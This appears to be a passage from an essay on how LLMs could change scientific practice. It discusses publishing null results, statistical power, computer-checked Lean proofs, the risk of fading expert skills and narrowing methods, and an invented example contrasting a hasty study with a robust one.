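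When researchers find no sign of the effect they were looking for, they often leave this null result in their files. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of US government-funded experiments in which researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. Another study compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Ninety-six percent of the ordinary papers reported a positive result, compared with 44 percent of the registered reports.

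Lee argues that leaving failures unpublished used to make sense, because finding someone else's failed experiment took longer than repeating it. An LLM can search thousands of dull reports, so a researcher could learn in an afternoon that three laboratories had already tried her idea. Lee also suspects that LLMs are too optimistic about new experiments because they learn from a literature in which nearly every experiment works. To test this, Lee proposes asking models to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, with and without access to records of related failures. Lee has not yet presented results from this test.

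LLMs make null results quicker to write up. An LLM can turn data, code and laboratory notes into a short report, which the researcher checks against her records. In Duede and colleagues' model, when chores take less time, researchers publish results they would otherwise have dropped. This is a benefit when those results are sound null findings. Publishing more of them would also reduce the advantage that careless laboratories have in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

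Lee doesn't want every failure published, and distinguishes sound studies that found nothing from studies whose methods failed. A null result is much stronger evidence against an effect when the study had high statistical power. Suppose an effect has an even chance of being real, and researchers use the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. If a study with 95 percent power finds nothing, the chance that the effect is real falls to 5 percent. If the study has 24 percent power, the average that Smaldino and McElreath found for small effects, the chance falls only to 44 percent. LLMs could help people mass-produce weak null results as easily as weak positive ones.

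### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, checking a proof can take very little effort. Proofs written in the language Lean are precise enough for a computer to confirm that each step follows from the ones before. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a referee could read, but the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

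Nobody had to trust Claude or Alpöge. People still had to check that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but they could do this by reading the statement and its definitions instead of the whole proof.

Proofs in ordinary prose don't have the protection of Lean's checking. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts and withdrew three of them within a day. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that one wrong sign had also undermined two proofs that depended on it. Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

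Programmers can have the same assurance about software if they can state exactly what a program should do. A computer can then prove that a sorting program works for every possible list, whereas ordinary tests cover only the lists someone tried. Computers can also check parts of statistics, such as by recalculating a *p*-value or proving that a formula follows from its assumptions.

A proof can't show that its assumptions are true of the world. The biologist with the wheat field could prove that her statistical test is valid if she assigned the bacterium to plots at random, but the proof wouldn't show that she did so, that her assistant labelled the samples correctly, or that her instruments were accurate. It also wouldn't show whether the fungus was worth studying. An LLM that checks her manuscript has the same limitations, because it has only what she wrote down.

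### Understanding and skill

Bender, Bergstrom and West's objection that researchers think by writing applies mainly to drafting with an LLM. An author who writes her own discussion section and then asks an LLM to criticize it still does the thinking. She may even think more, as the ICML authors who ran new experiments did. She loses much of that benefit if she also lets the model write her reply to the criticism.

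The worry about fading skills is harder to answer, because these checks need people who can tell a real error from a false alarm. Torrey could dismiss a supposed error because he knew which measurements astrophysicists distrust. Someone who has relied on LLMs since her first year of training might not have learned that. Studies of error detection provide little evidence about this risk, since many of the experts who confirmed the errors learned their fields before chatbots existed. Supervisors could ask students to look for errors themselves before they see the model's list. This takes longer, but it keeps the students in practice and shows them what they miss.

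In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that scientists may mistake AI output for their own understanding. They also fear that research will narrow to questions and methods that suit AI while scientists believe they are still exploring every possibility.

Gao and Xiao found some evidence of narrowing in a pilot study in which 150 agents tested the same six hypotheses about trading in a stock-market fund. The agents disagreed, as human teams do, but they used a narrower range of methods than human teams, and each family of models tended to use particular methods. When the agents saw five top-rated reports, their answers converged, largely because they imitated those reports. A field that relied on one or two models could therefore reach agreement without having tested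 the alternatives.

The Riemann proof shows that a result can be certain before people understand it. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed a version only 76,000 lines long, but mathematicians who want to know why the hypothesis is true still have to study the argument. Misunderstanding is more dangerous in empirical research, where no proof checker can verify the conclusion. Before submitting a paper, a researcher could try explaining, without the model's help, why she chose each analysis and what result would have changed her mind.

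### One study done two ways

In this invented example, an education researcher named Leila has test scores from 40 schools, half of which moved to a later start time. Her analysis suggests that the later start raised mathematics scores by four points out of 100. An LLM has saved her 60 hours on code, figures and writing.

In one version, she submits the paper immediately and spends the 60 hours on a second paper about attendance, using records from the same schools. Journals accept both. The first paper reports a gain of four points and doesn't mention that she left out three schools that closed during the study.

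In the other version, she spends 10 hours having an agent rebuild her analysis from the methods section, with the results hidden. The agent gets a different number because that section doesn't mention the three closed schools, so she adds an explanation. She spends another 15 hours on robustness tests. Before running any, she and the agent list 24 reasonable analyses. All 24 show a gain, but only 14 are statistically significant. She uses the last 35 hours to repeat the study with records from a neighbouring district, where the gain is one and a half points. She publishes one paper that reports all 24 analyses and the results from both districts.

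A school board deciding whether to change its timetable would learn much more from the second version, but a promotion committee that counts papers would give Leila twice as much credit for the first.
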